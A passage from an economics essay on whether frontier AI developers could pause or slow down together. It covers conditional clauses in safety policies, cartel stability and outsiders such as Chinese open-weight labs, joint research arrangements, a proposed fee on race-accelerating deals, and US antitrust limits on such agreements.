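Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, describes a collective action problem. If one company paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to following the industry-wide measures only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

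Other developers wrote similar conditions into their policies in 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to announce any such change. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said the company's adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

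Under OpenAI's clause, the safeguards apply until a rival drops its own. Like a trigger strategy, this discourages a rival that would suffer from the response, but it also lets one careless company lower standards elsewhere. Anthropic's industry-wide commitments, by contrast, begin only once the others have acted. If Anthropic had to be sure of four rivals and gave each an independent 90% chance of complying, it would be only 66% confident in all four, compared with 90% if there were one rival.

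Anthropic refuses to pause unless it has a significant lead. This condition protects it from losing first place, but would achieve little if every developer adopted it. Only one company can be significantly ahead of all the others, so the promise would bind at most one developer, and none in a close race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a close race is also where a leader has the most to gain from letting its rival draw level.

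A developer with a long lead could still pause for part of it. If it were nine months ahead, it could pause for six and remain ahead, even if its rival did not pause. But two developers that were level would each have to wait for the other to pause first, unless they agreed to pause on the same date.

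## Firms outside the agreement

Even if leaders and laggards agree on terms, some developers may refuse to sign. Economists call the firms outside a cartel a competitive fringe. When the members hold back, the fringe expands and takes part of the gain, so each member must consider whether it would do better outside.

### What an outsider gains

d’Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, model an industry of identical firms whose cost per extra unit rises as they produce more. Some of the firms form a cartel and set the price. The outsiders accept that price and expand until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. The cartel serves the remaining customers, and it picks the price that gives its members the highest joint profit.

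In one example, *n* firms face a demand of *n*(1 − *p*) at a price of *p*, and producing *q* units costs a firm *q*²/2. If *k* firms form a cartel, each member earns *n*²/(2(4*n*² − *k*²)) and each outsider earns 2*n*⁴/(4*n*² − *k*²)². The table gives the profits for five firms, scaled so that each earns 100 when all five compete.

| Members | Each member | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 100 |
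| 1 | 101.0 | 102.0 |
| 2 | 104.2 | 108.5 |
| 3 | 109.9 | 120.8 |
| 4 | 119.0 | 141.7 |
| 5 | 133.3 | |

Every firm gains from the cartel, but the outsiders gain more than the members. With three members, the price is 10% higher than under competition. Each member sells 23% less and each outsider 10% more, so the outsiders replace 29% of the output that the members withhold. Stigler had noticed the same problem with mergers, writing that each firm would encourage the promoter in almost every way but would not take part.

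When a firm leaves the cartel, though, the price falls, so the firm earns less than outsiders did before it left. d'Aspremont and colleagues therefore call a cartel stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, once the price has adjusted. In this example, a cartel of three is stable because a member that left would earn 108.5 instead of 109.9, and an outsider that joined would earn 119.0 instead of 120.8. A member of a cartel of four would gain by leaving, earning 120.8 instead of 119.0. Three is the only stable size in this example however many firms there are, as long as there are at least four.

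With a finite number of identical firms, some stable cartel always exists. One can be found by starting with a single member and adding others until the next firm would rather stay out. With infinitely many tiny firms, no cartel is stable, because no single departure affects the price.

Outsiders gain less from an agreement if they lack the chips to expand or if customers don't regard their products as substitutes. Posada finds that outsiders don't necessarily free ride on a cartel when the firms' products differ. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that if American developers slowed down, the revenue they lost wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese developers.

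### Why a stable group can stay small

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce. A simplified version of his logic fits AI developers. Suppose each firm's restraint lowers its own payoff by 10 but raises every firm's payoff, including its own, by 3. With *k* members, each member gets 3*k* − 10 and each outsider gets 3*k*. The members restrain themselves only if doing so raises their combined payoff.

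| Members | Each member if they hold back | Each outsider | A member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| 6 | 8 | 18 | 15 |

If only three firms held back, each would lose, so they don't. If four hold back, each gains 2. If one of the four left, the other three would stop holding back and it would get nothing, so it stays. A fifth firm would get 5 by joining but 12 by staying out, because the other four would hold back without it. The stable group therefore has four members, however many firms exist.

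With five firms, the group of four brings the industry a total of 20, out of a possible 25. With ten firms, it brings 80 out of a possible 200. Barrett likewise concluded that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

A larger benefit makes the group even smaller. If each firm's restraint were worth 6 to every firm instead of 3, two firms could gain by holding back even if no other firm did, and a third would do better by staying out. Together, the ten firms would gain only 100 of a possible 500.

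These results depend on how the remaining members react. If one of the four members left and the other three kept to the agreement, the firm that left would get 9 instead of 2, so the group would break up. The results also assume that each firm's restraint adds the same benefit. If the danger instead came from whichever developer was most reckless, restraint might be worth 15 to each of five firms, but only if all five restrained themselves. Each would then get 5 by staying in the agreement and nothing by leaving, so all five would stay. But a single firm could prevent any benefit by refusing to join.

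Real treaties attract more members than the simple model predicts. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* gives an average of 25 countries per environmental agreement. But a treaty can attract many members by requiring little of them. In the Kyoto Protocol's first period, 35 countries committed to cutting their emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels.

### Minimum membership, new firms and rival groups

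Firms could sign a contract that takes effect only once enough of them have signed. If ten firms required all ten to sign, a firm that refused would earn nothing instead of 20. But the other nine could earn 17 each by going ahead without it, and the firm that refused would then earn 27. The requirement therefore deters refusal only if the firms can't waive it. A minimum of seven would be easier to reach, and exactly seven firms would join. They would earn 11 each while the three outsiders earned 21 each, so the ten would still have to decide which three stayed out.

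New firms can break up an agreement if they take business from its members, as they did in many of the historical cartels. Suppose each outsider takes 0.5 from every member that holds back. With five firms, each member of the group of four earns 1.5. Three newcomers reduce that to zero, and if a fourth arrives, the group needs a fifth member to make restraint worthwhile.

The model also allows for only one agreement. If eight firms formed two separate groups of four, each firm would get 14. A firm that left would get only 12, because its group would collapse. An article on VoxEU similarly concludes that emissions would still fall if climate talks among the twenty or so largest emitters ended in two or three competing treaties. American and Chinese developers might therefore achieve some restraint through separate agreements, provided each group could see that the other was keeping its own.

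### The outsiders of 2026

Meta is partly outside the agreement. It accepted controls on its own models by joining the White House accord, but it hasn't promised to limit how fast it develops AI, and Zuckerberg has implied that the industry doesn't need to slow down. Meta is also close to the leaders: its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, scored about the same on the research organisation Epoch AI's index of general capability as models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released two months earlier. The margins of error are wide, but Meta could make more difference to a short pause than any Chinese company.

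The main Chinese developers are large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and startups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, most of them release their best models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

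Open-weight models are a problem for any agreement because their developers can't recall them or control how people use them. Even if a developer joined later, its earlier models would stay in circulation. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing frontier models' cyber risks doesn't appear to cover open models.

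### How far behind they are

Researchers measure an outsider's lag by finding when the leaders first released a model that performed equally well. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), applies this method to cyber tasks. It puts the lag of the best open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short tasks and nearly seven on simulated attacks against whole networks, though AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it used fewer tests.

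Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results, including one for GLM-5.3 from October. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in general ability.

| Date in 2026 | Tester | What it tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | Five fields, including cyber and mathematics | About 8 months |
| May | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
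| Mid-year | AISI | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| September | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October | Epoch AI | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months |

The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about level with models released two months earlier. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months because it included tests that weren't public, which developers can't easily train for.

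In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's lead had collapsed, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a ranking based on users' preferences. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

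China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) cites a similar gap of 2.7% from March, when the best American model scored 1,503 in a preference ranking and the best Chinese one 1,464. These percentages can mislead, because on the usual scale for such rankings, those scores mean that people preferred the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The scores don't measure how many months the Chinese developer would need to catch up.

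The gap may be growing again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as the United States closed loopholes for renting chips and American developers made their models harder to copy.

### Beijing's answer to the September proposals

In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The Straits Times reports in *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) that China's state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

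WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responded on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. American agencies had just accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation, or training their own models on the outputs of American ones. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies used distillation and that the United States wanted a monopoly.

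None of this was a refusal to discuss safety. Guo said all parties should work together on AI, and a senior Chinese security official published his own warning about foreign countries with advanced AI. But Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wanted China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power.

Her question reveals a weakness in the proposal as a bargain, because a restriction encourages an outsider to join only if joining would lift it. If Chinese developers will lose access to American chips whether or not they slow down, the restrictions preserve the American lead but give those developers no reason to slow down. Washington could offer limited access in return for verified restraint, but this would shrink the lead that Amodei thinks makes pacing possible.

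### How long a pause could last

If the members stop all progress and the nearest outsider, *L* months behind, keeps advancing as fast as the frontier did before the pause, the outsider catches up after *L* months. A lag of four to seven months therefore allows a full pause of the same length. Even if every leader stopped completely for six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay, the outsider would close only about 20% to 35% of that lag. If Meta stayed out and was still two months behind, it would catch up in two months.

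Outsiders may slow down when they have nobody to follow. Let *u* be the pace they could manage on their own, as a fraction of the frontier's earlier pace. If they slowed to that pace immediately, they would catch up after *L*/*u* months.

| Outsiders' own pace (*u*) | 4-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 months | 7 months |
| 75% | 5.3 months | 9.3 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 14 months |
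| 25% | 16 months | 28 months |

Firms outside the agreement probably wouldn't slow down immediately, because they could still learn from the leaders' latest models. If *u* is 50% and the help from following the leaders shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap, the outsiders catch up after 5.5 to 9.7 months, instead of the 8 to 14 months it would take if they lost that help immediately.

The members could also slow down without stopping. If they advance at a share *v* of their old pace, and the help outsiders get from following them falls in proportion, their lead lasts *L*/(*u*(1 − *v*)) months. At half speed with *u* at 50%, that is 16 to 28 months. The members give up 8 to 14 months of progress over that time, the same as in a full pause. Slowing down therefore doesn't let them give up more progress before they lose the lead, but it gives safety researchers more calendar time.

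### Whether outsiders would slow down

Nobody has measured *u*. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them, which suggests that following roughly halves the gap. The estimate doesn't show how fast Chinese developers would advance during a pause, when they would keep what they had already learned.

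Besides distilling the leaders' models, Chinese developers can read about promising techniques, adopt methods that others have shown to work, and train on similar data. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. Just as a rider in front has to face the wind, a Chinese developer that caught up would have to make more discoveries itself.

Chinese developers also have far fewer chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power for AI. Heffernan reports an estimate by the think tank Institute for Progress that an advantage of this size in training would produce a lead of about 13 months without distillation. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time, it adds about 3.3 months. Halving American developers' training compute would then reduce the lead to about 9.8 months.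 A cap could therefore remove much of a developer's computing power without eliminating its lead.

Longer delays before release might not reduce the real gap between American and Chinese developers. If American developers held back each model for six more months, Chinese developers would have six months' less material to learn from. The gap between released models might shrink, but the unreleased American models would be as far ahead as before. As ChinaTalk acknowledges, the delays wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities.

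The better arguments that outsiders would keep going concern money. In AISI's tests, tasks that cost $12.50 each with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. Low prices could attract the customers outsiders need to fund their research. However, when CAISI compared the same DeepSeek model with a small American one of similar ability, DeepSeek's cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. A model that is cheap to run also doesn't show that its developer could afford to advance the frontier alone.

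State support could make up for low sales. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but Heffernan notes that Chinese government funds complicate the comparison. The state might also spend more if it saw a chance to take the lead. Money can't immediately replace missing chips, though, so state support would probably matter more the longer a pause lasted.

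### What restraint achieves if outsiders ignore it

A pause can be useful even if outsiders never slow down. Suppose the leaders stop indefinitely and the outsiders keep advancing at the frontier's old pace. After a year, the world's best model will be five to eight months beyond where the frontier was when the pause began, instead of 12. The leaders will have delayed the most dangerous systems by four to seven months but lost first place.

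The delay does less to reduce dangers that don't require the best model. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published but not yet released security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. A pause among the leaders wouldn't remove such models, and might leave defenders with fewer new tools against them.

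The leaders should also decide how much of their lead to use up. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead to be as large as possible. If the required lead keeps growing, the pause it was meant to allow never begins. Developers could avoid this by setting a minimum lead in advance, such as ending a pause when independent tests put the nearest outsider two months behind. If outsiders slowed to half their earlier pace as soon as the pause began, a four-month lead would allow a four-month pause, and a seven-month lead would allow a ten-month pause.

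## Joint research and agreements to limit research

Developers that slow down together still have to decide how much research to do, and they may make some of those decisions jointly. Joint decisions can lead them to do either more research or less, depending on how much each developer's work helps its rivals.

### Why one half is the dividing line

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that first choose how much research to do and then compete by choosing how much to sell. Research that lowers one firm's unit cost by 1 also lowers its rival's by β, the spillover, for which the rival pays nothing.

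This affects B in two ways. In the market of the earlier output cartel, B sells two-thirds of a unit more for each 1 that its own cost falls, and a third of a unit less for each 1 that A's cost falls. A's research therefore changes B's sales by

2β/3 − 1/3 = (2β − 1)/3,

which is positive when β is above one half. Firms that choose their research separately ignore this effect. If they choose it together to maximise their joint profit, they do more research when β is above one half, because they count the help they give each other. When β is below one half they count the harm, and do less.

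The model also applies to research that improves quality, because making a unit worth 1 more to buyers has the same effect as cutting its cost by 1. The table uses the earlier market and assumes that a firm spends 2*x*² to improve its own product by *x*. The improvements include what each firm gains from its rival's research.

| Spillover | Spending per firm, set separately | Spending per firm, set jointly | Improvement, set separately | Improvement, set jointly |
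|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 411 | 124 | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| 50% | 261 | 261 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| 90% | 138 | 502 | 15.8 | 30.1 |

At a spillover of 10%, deciding jointly how much research to do nearly halves progress and raises each firm's profit from 1,637 to 1,715, even though the firms still compete for customers. If they also colluded on sales, they would keep more of the earnings from research and do more of it, so each product would improve by 9.8 instead of 8.6. AI developers that also fixed prices would therefore slow down less than those that coordinated only their research.

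The dividing line is one half for any number of firms. It falls if their products are less alike, because an improvement then takes fewer customers from rivals. If each firm's sales lower its rival's price only half as much as they lower its own, the line is one quarter.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin conclude that the public would want more research than the firms do under any of these arrangements, but research in their model is never dangerous. Suppose each unit of research by either firm also adds an expected accident loss to both. Once that loss exceeds about 22, a joint decision cuts research even at a spillover of 90%.

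### Capability secrets and safety findings

By this logic, developers deciding jointly would do less capability research if few of their secrets leak, and more safety research if safety findings spread widely. The evidence on both points is indirect.

In a correction to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) argue that generic research spills over to other firms more than applied development work does, because a firm has more trouble keeping the benefits to itself. By this reasoning, a general method for detecting deception in AI models should spill over more than a trick that speeds up one company's training code. Developers also publish some of their safety research, so its spillover is high, though a rival may have to adapt the findings to its own models.

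ChinaTalk's estimate that following the leaders roughly halves Chinese developers' lag suggests that a good deal of capability research leaks, perhaps more than companies would like. The speed of copying matters too. If a training method stays useful for 12 months, rivals who copy it after three months get 75% of the benefit, while those who take nine get 25%. The dividing line in this example is six months, and the best open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which could put them on either side of that line. But that lag measures the performance of whole models, and individual methods may spread faster or slower. If capability secrets leak at around this rate, a joint decision based only on competition would change capability research very little, so the danger would have to be the developers' reason to slow down.

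Some research, such as work on better ways to find a model's mistakes, makes models both safer and easier to sell. Suppose one firm's project takes business worth 3 from a rival but gives the rival safety findings worth 4. The rival gains 1, so the two firms would expand the project if they decided jointly. If the findings are worth only 2, the rival loses 1, and the firms would shrink the project even though it makes both firms' models safer. Developers could avoid this by limiting only capability research, but they would have to agree on which projects counted as capability research and which as safety research.

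Shared safety research could also speed up each developer's own work. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* presents a model of firms that do both joint and separate research, in which each kind reinforces the other.

### Four ways to organise research

Firms can coordinate their research budgets, share their results, do both or do neither. *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) compares these four arrangements. The table applies them to the same market, with a spillover of 10% when firms don't share results. The figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because spillovers in this type of model apply to spending, so each dollar A spends on research benefits B as much as spending ten cents on its own research would.

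| Arrangement | Spending per firm | Improvement in each product | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate research | 365 | 14.2 | 1,635 |
| Joint budgets only (an R&D cartel) | 111 | 7.8 | 1,704 |
| Shared results only | 50 | 7.1 | 1,744 |
| Joint budgets and shared results | 225 | 15.0 | 1,800 |

Firms that share research results but set their own budgets make the least progress, because each would rather let the other pay for research that both will receive. According to Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, this is true whatever the level of spillover, and firms that both share results and set budgets jointly make the most progress. Firms that do both avoid paying twice for the same discovery and can't leave the funding to each other. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, note that doing both also brings the lowest prices and the highest profits.

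A cap on training runs is closest to an R&D cartel, since developers would agree on how much training to do but each would keep its own results. Developers share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but they have no joint budgets apart from the Forum's help with funding safety research.

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for safety problems. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the tests covered only models already released, possibly because the companies feared that working on unreleased ones would attract regulators. The companies shared results but not a research budget, so in theory each had a reason to leave the work to the other. But a two-way exchange limits free riding, because a company that tests its rival's models carelessly can expect careless testing in return. Testing released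 models also reveals little about how their developer built them. Testing unreleased models would catch dangers earlier, but it would show each company what the other was about to sell.

Shared safety tests would work better with a joint budget. If five developers each spend $10 million on similar tests of whether their models help people make biological weapons, they could instead build one set for $2 million each, or keep spending $10 million each and cover five times as many dangers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also lists pooled computing power and jointly built models for safety research as options.

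A merged project would have a joint budget and shared results. OpenAI's charter contains a promise of this kind, to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead objects that the charter doesn't define which projects qualify or what counts as close. In the table, combining budgets and results produces the most progress, and for less money than separate research. A merger therefore wouldn't slow AI down by itself. It would remove a rival that could get ahead if a developer slowed down, and whoever ran the merged project would choose its speed.

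Some developers would also have little reason to share their research. *Research Joint Ventures Cartelization with Asymmetric R&D Spillovers* finds that a firm would rather keep competing than share results under a joint budget when little of its own research leaks and much of its competitor's does. A secretive developer whose rival publishes its models and methods is in roughly that position, because it already gets much of what the rival could offer.

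### What Sematech did to research spending

In 1987, 14 American chip makers founded Sematech, a research consortium to improve methods of making chips. Its budget was about $200 million a year, nearly half of it from the Department of Defense. Each member contributed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and could do as much of its own research as it liked.

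Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked whether Sematech led its members to spend more on research that helped the whole industry, or let them spend less by avoiding duplication. They compared research spending as a share of sales at 71 firms, including six members, before and after Sematech began. Members' spending fell by about 1.4% of sales relative to other firms, or roughly $300 million a year. Irwin and Klenow concluded that the members were avoiding duplication. If 14 firms replaced 14 identical $10 million projects with one shared project, they would together spend $130 million less and learn just as much.

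When Flamm and Wang reran the analysis on the original data, the estimate depended on how they weighted the firms. When firms with more assets got more weight, members' spending fell by about 1.5 percentage points, as published. When all firms got equal weight, it fell by only a hundredth of a point, compared with the published fall of about 1 point. Flamm and Wang also argued that a fall in spending wouldn't prove that members had avoided duplicating research, because firms that set budgets jointly may cut research when spillovers are low.

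Sematech's members evidently thought it was worth paying for, since they contributed more after the government subsidy ended in 1996 than they had before. But three of the original 14 had left by early 1993, complaining that Sematech was giving too much money to equipment makers. Sematech had tried to reserve some benefits for members by barring equipment makers from selling jointly developed machines to non-members for a year. It dropped the rule in 1991 after outsiders and the equipment makers objected.

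Sematech was meant to speed up progress, and from 1992 it explicitly aimed to shorten the time between new generations of technology. Its members could therefore have spent less on research and still advanced faster. An AI agreement that limited only research budgets could likewise allow faster progress if the developers also shared what they learned.

### Where competition would go if training were capped

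Firms that cooperate on one thing often keep competing on another, which economists call semicollusion. Fershtman and Muller (1986), in *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets*, studied firms that agree on prices but compete by building capacity. Fershtman and Gandal (1994), in *Disadvantageous Semicollusion*, argued that the value of such an agreement depends on how it affects the competition that remains.

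Suppose two firms each earn 40 while they compete on price. They then agree on a higher price, which raises their joint profit from 80 to 200, and divide sales according to capacity. Extra capacity costs 70, and a firm that builds it alone gets 90% of sales. At the old price, a firm that built alone would earn 72 − 70 = 2 instead of 40, so neither builds. At the new price, a firm earns 180 − 70 = 110 by building alone, which is more than the 100 it earns if neither builds. If its rival builds, it earns 30 by building too and 20 by not building. Both firms therefore build and earn 30 each, less than the 40 they earned without the agreement.

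A cap on training would reverse the usual case, because developers would cooperate on research and compete on everything else.

| Where rivalry could move | Likely effect on danger |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Raises it, because each training run achieves more |
| More computing power for running models | Raises it, because existing models can work for longer or in larger numbers |
| Stockpiles of chips | Raises it later, when the cap ends |
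| Lower prices | Raises it if more people misuse cheap models |
| Safety and reliability | Lowers it, if customers can judge them |

If chips and algorithms each double what a developer can achieve in a year, capabilities on this measure grow fourfold. A cap on computing power should cut that to twofold. But if developers move their researchers to work on algorithms and triple algorithmic efficiency each year, growth falls only to threefold. Developers may also keep buying chips during the cap. One that normally doubles its stock every year would have 41% more after six months, and could start a much larger training run the day the cap ended.

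Developers could also limit algorithms and chip purchases, but each extra limit would need its own definition and inspections. They might prefer to keep competing in ways that do little harm. If large customers paid more for models that passed demanding safety tests, developers would put some of the effort displaced by the cap into passing those tests.

Cooperation can also spread beyond research. Sovinsky and Helland found evidence consistent with research joint ventures helping firms to collude, which would harm customers even if the research was valuable. But the overall effect of partial collusion is hard to predict. Brod and Shivakumar (1999) show in *Advantageous Semi-Collusion* that when firms agree on output but compete in research that leaks to rivals, the firms and their customers may all gain or all lose.

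### A fee on cooperation that speeds up the race

Two developers that pool data or computing power may release a dangerous system sooner. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) shows that such cooperation increases the expected damage unless the developers pay for the extra risk. (A Pigouvian tax equals the harm an activity does to others.) The paper proposes a matchmaker that takes no part in the race. It helps developers find useful deals, charges a fee for each one and spends the money on safety research.

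The model assumes that a system released after τ years of safety research is safe with probability 1 − exp(−λτ), where a higher λ means faster safety progress. An unsafe release causes damage *D*. Developers' values grow at a rate μ, and a deal raises the combined value of two developers by a fraction *g*. The fee is

λ exp(−λτ) × *D* × 2*g*/μ.

The last term is how much earlier the release happens because of the deal. If λ is 0.3, there are three years of safety research, damage is $1 trillion, *g* is 5% and μ is 50% a year, the release has a 41% chance of being unsafe. The deal brings it forward by 0.2 years, which adds about 2.4 percentage points to that chance and $24 billion to the expected damage. Two developers worth $300 billion each would gain $30 billion from the deal, so they would pay the fee and go ahead, but two worth $200 billion each would not, because they would gain only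 $20 billion.

This fee may be too high because the formula adds together the time each of the two developers saves. If only the date of the first release matters, the deal brings it forward by 0.1 years, and the fee should be about $12 billion.

Developers could also avoid the fee by dealing with each other directly, because using the matchmaker is voluntary. Kapelko assumes that this would cost them more than the fee, because they would have to find compatible assets, draw up contracts and verify compliance themselves. That is hard to believe when the fee is $24 billion. The matchmaker could threaten to exclude developers that went around it, but in the example each developer gains only $3 billion from a deal after paying its half of the fee, and would save $12 billion by avoiding the fee. With one deal a year and a discount factor of 0.8, exclusion would cost a developer exactly $12 billion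 in future gains, the same amount it would save, so the threat would barely work.

The scheme also depends on what research the fees fund. If too much of it improves capabilities as well as safety, the money speeds up the race more than it helps safety catch up. For example, if a dollar of capability work speeds up the race three times as much as a dollar of safety work helps safety, capability work must stay below 25% of the funding. Above that limit, extra deals cannot make the scheme work. Kapelko would therefore fund only projects whose results correlate little with models' general capability scores, but acknowledges that researchers still disagree about how much interpretability (the study of how models work internally) contributes to safety.

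## Antitrust law and the stability of an agreement

Partners in a lawful research venture can sue a partner that breaks the contract, but cartel members can't, because courts refuse to enforce an agreement that the law forbids. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer that races alone earns $14 billion a year, while its pacing rival earns $3 billion instead of the $10 billion each would earn if both paced. Under ordinary contract damages, the defector would owe its rival the $7 billion difference. It would keep only $7 billion, less than it would have earned by pacing. Pacing would also be the better response to a rival that raced, since a developer would earn $3 billion and collect $7 billion in damages, compared with $6 billion if it raced too. If a court could rule immediately, the agreement would hold without either developer having to be patient or threaten to resume the race.

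Real courts take years to award damages. At an annual discount factor of 0.8, and without interest, damages of 7 are worth about 4.5 today if the defector pays them after two years and 3.6 after three. The defector gained 4, so even damages it was certain to pay wouldn't deter it if they came three years later.

Members of an illegal cartel also have to hide, so they can't publish their terms or openly hire inspectors. As a result, they misunderstand each other more often and catch fewer cheats. In the United States and the European Union, leniency programs let the first member to confess escape government penalties.

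Suppose two developers with a discount factor of 0.8 secretly agree to pace. Each year the authorities have a 20% chance of discovering the agreement. If they do, they fine each developer $9 billion and end the agreement, after which both race. If one developer defects, both race from the next year on, but the authorities can still discover the old agreement that year and fine them.

| | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of defecting |
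|---|---|---|
| No law against it | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Fines without leniency | 37.1 | 36.6 |
| Fines, with leniency for a defector that confesses | 37.1 | 38.0 |

The fines remove most of the reason to stay in the agreement, and leniency removes the rest.

Developers that announced a safety agreement wouldn't have to hide their meetings or their inspectors. Leniency for confessing would also matter less, because a developer would have little to confess once the terms were public. But if the agreement was illegal, courts still wouldn't enforce it, and anyone who wanted to sue would already have the evidence.

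### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company can lawfully slow down by itself. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds, including price fixing and bare agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the justification.

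A joint pause looks like an output limit, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Holland & Knight advise that an agreement's wording and structure matter. A court would treat companies that invested jointly in safety research and set their own development schedules more leniently than companies that promised to slow down together. Developers could also argue that a pause limits quality rather than output. Courts hesitate to condemn unfamiliar arrangements automatically, so this argument might at least win developers a case-by-case review.

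Even then, safety might not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, courts consider how an agreement affects competition, so defendants can't justify it by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The case for pacing AI development is close to that argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had no part in any transaction. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out, with triple damages at stake and state attorneys general free to sue whatever the federal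 government decides.

A shared safety standard is more likely to survive an antitrust challenge than an agreement to slow development. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted that private product standards can help competition if they rest on expert judgment and the process prevents members' commercial interests from biasing them. Buyers who can't judge a model's safety themselves could choose more easily if every developer ran the same tests.

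The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason, and if the partners notify the government, their liability is limited to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. But the Act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict a partner's other research, unless the partners need the restriction to protect the venture's information. The Act could therefore protect five developers who build tests for dangerous abilities together, but probably not an agreement among them to postpone their own training runs.

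### Carmakers that held back cleaner technology

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four largest American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing smog-control devices. They shared patents without royalties, so no company could gain much of a lead by inventing a better device, and they allegedly agreed to install devices only on the same dates. The government said that in 1964 they tried to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models, although they could have fitted them to the 1966 models. The carmakers fitted the controls to the 1966 models after the state approved devices from other manufacturers.

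The carmakers settled the case in October 1969, without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential research on those controls, and it required them to license the shared patents to other firms.

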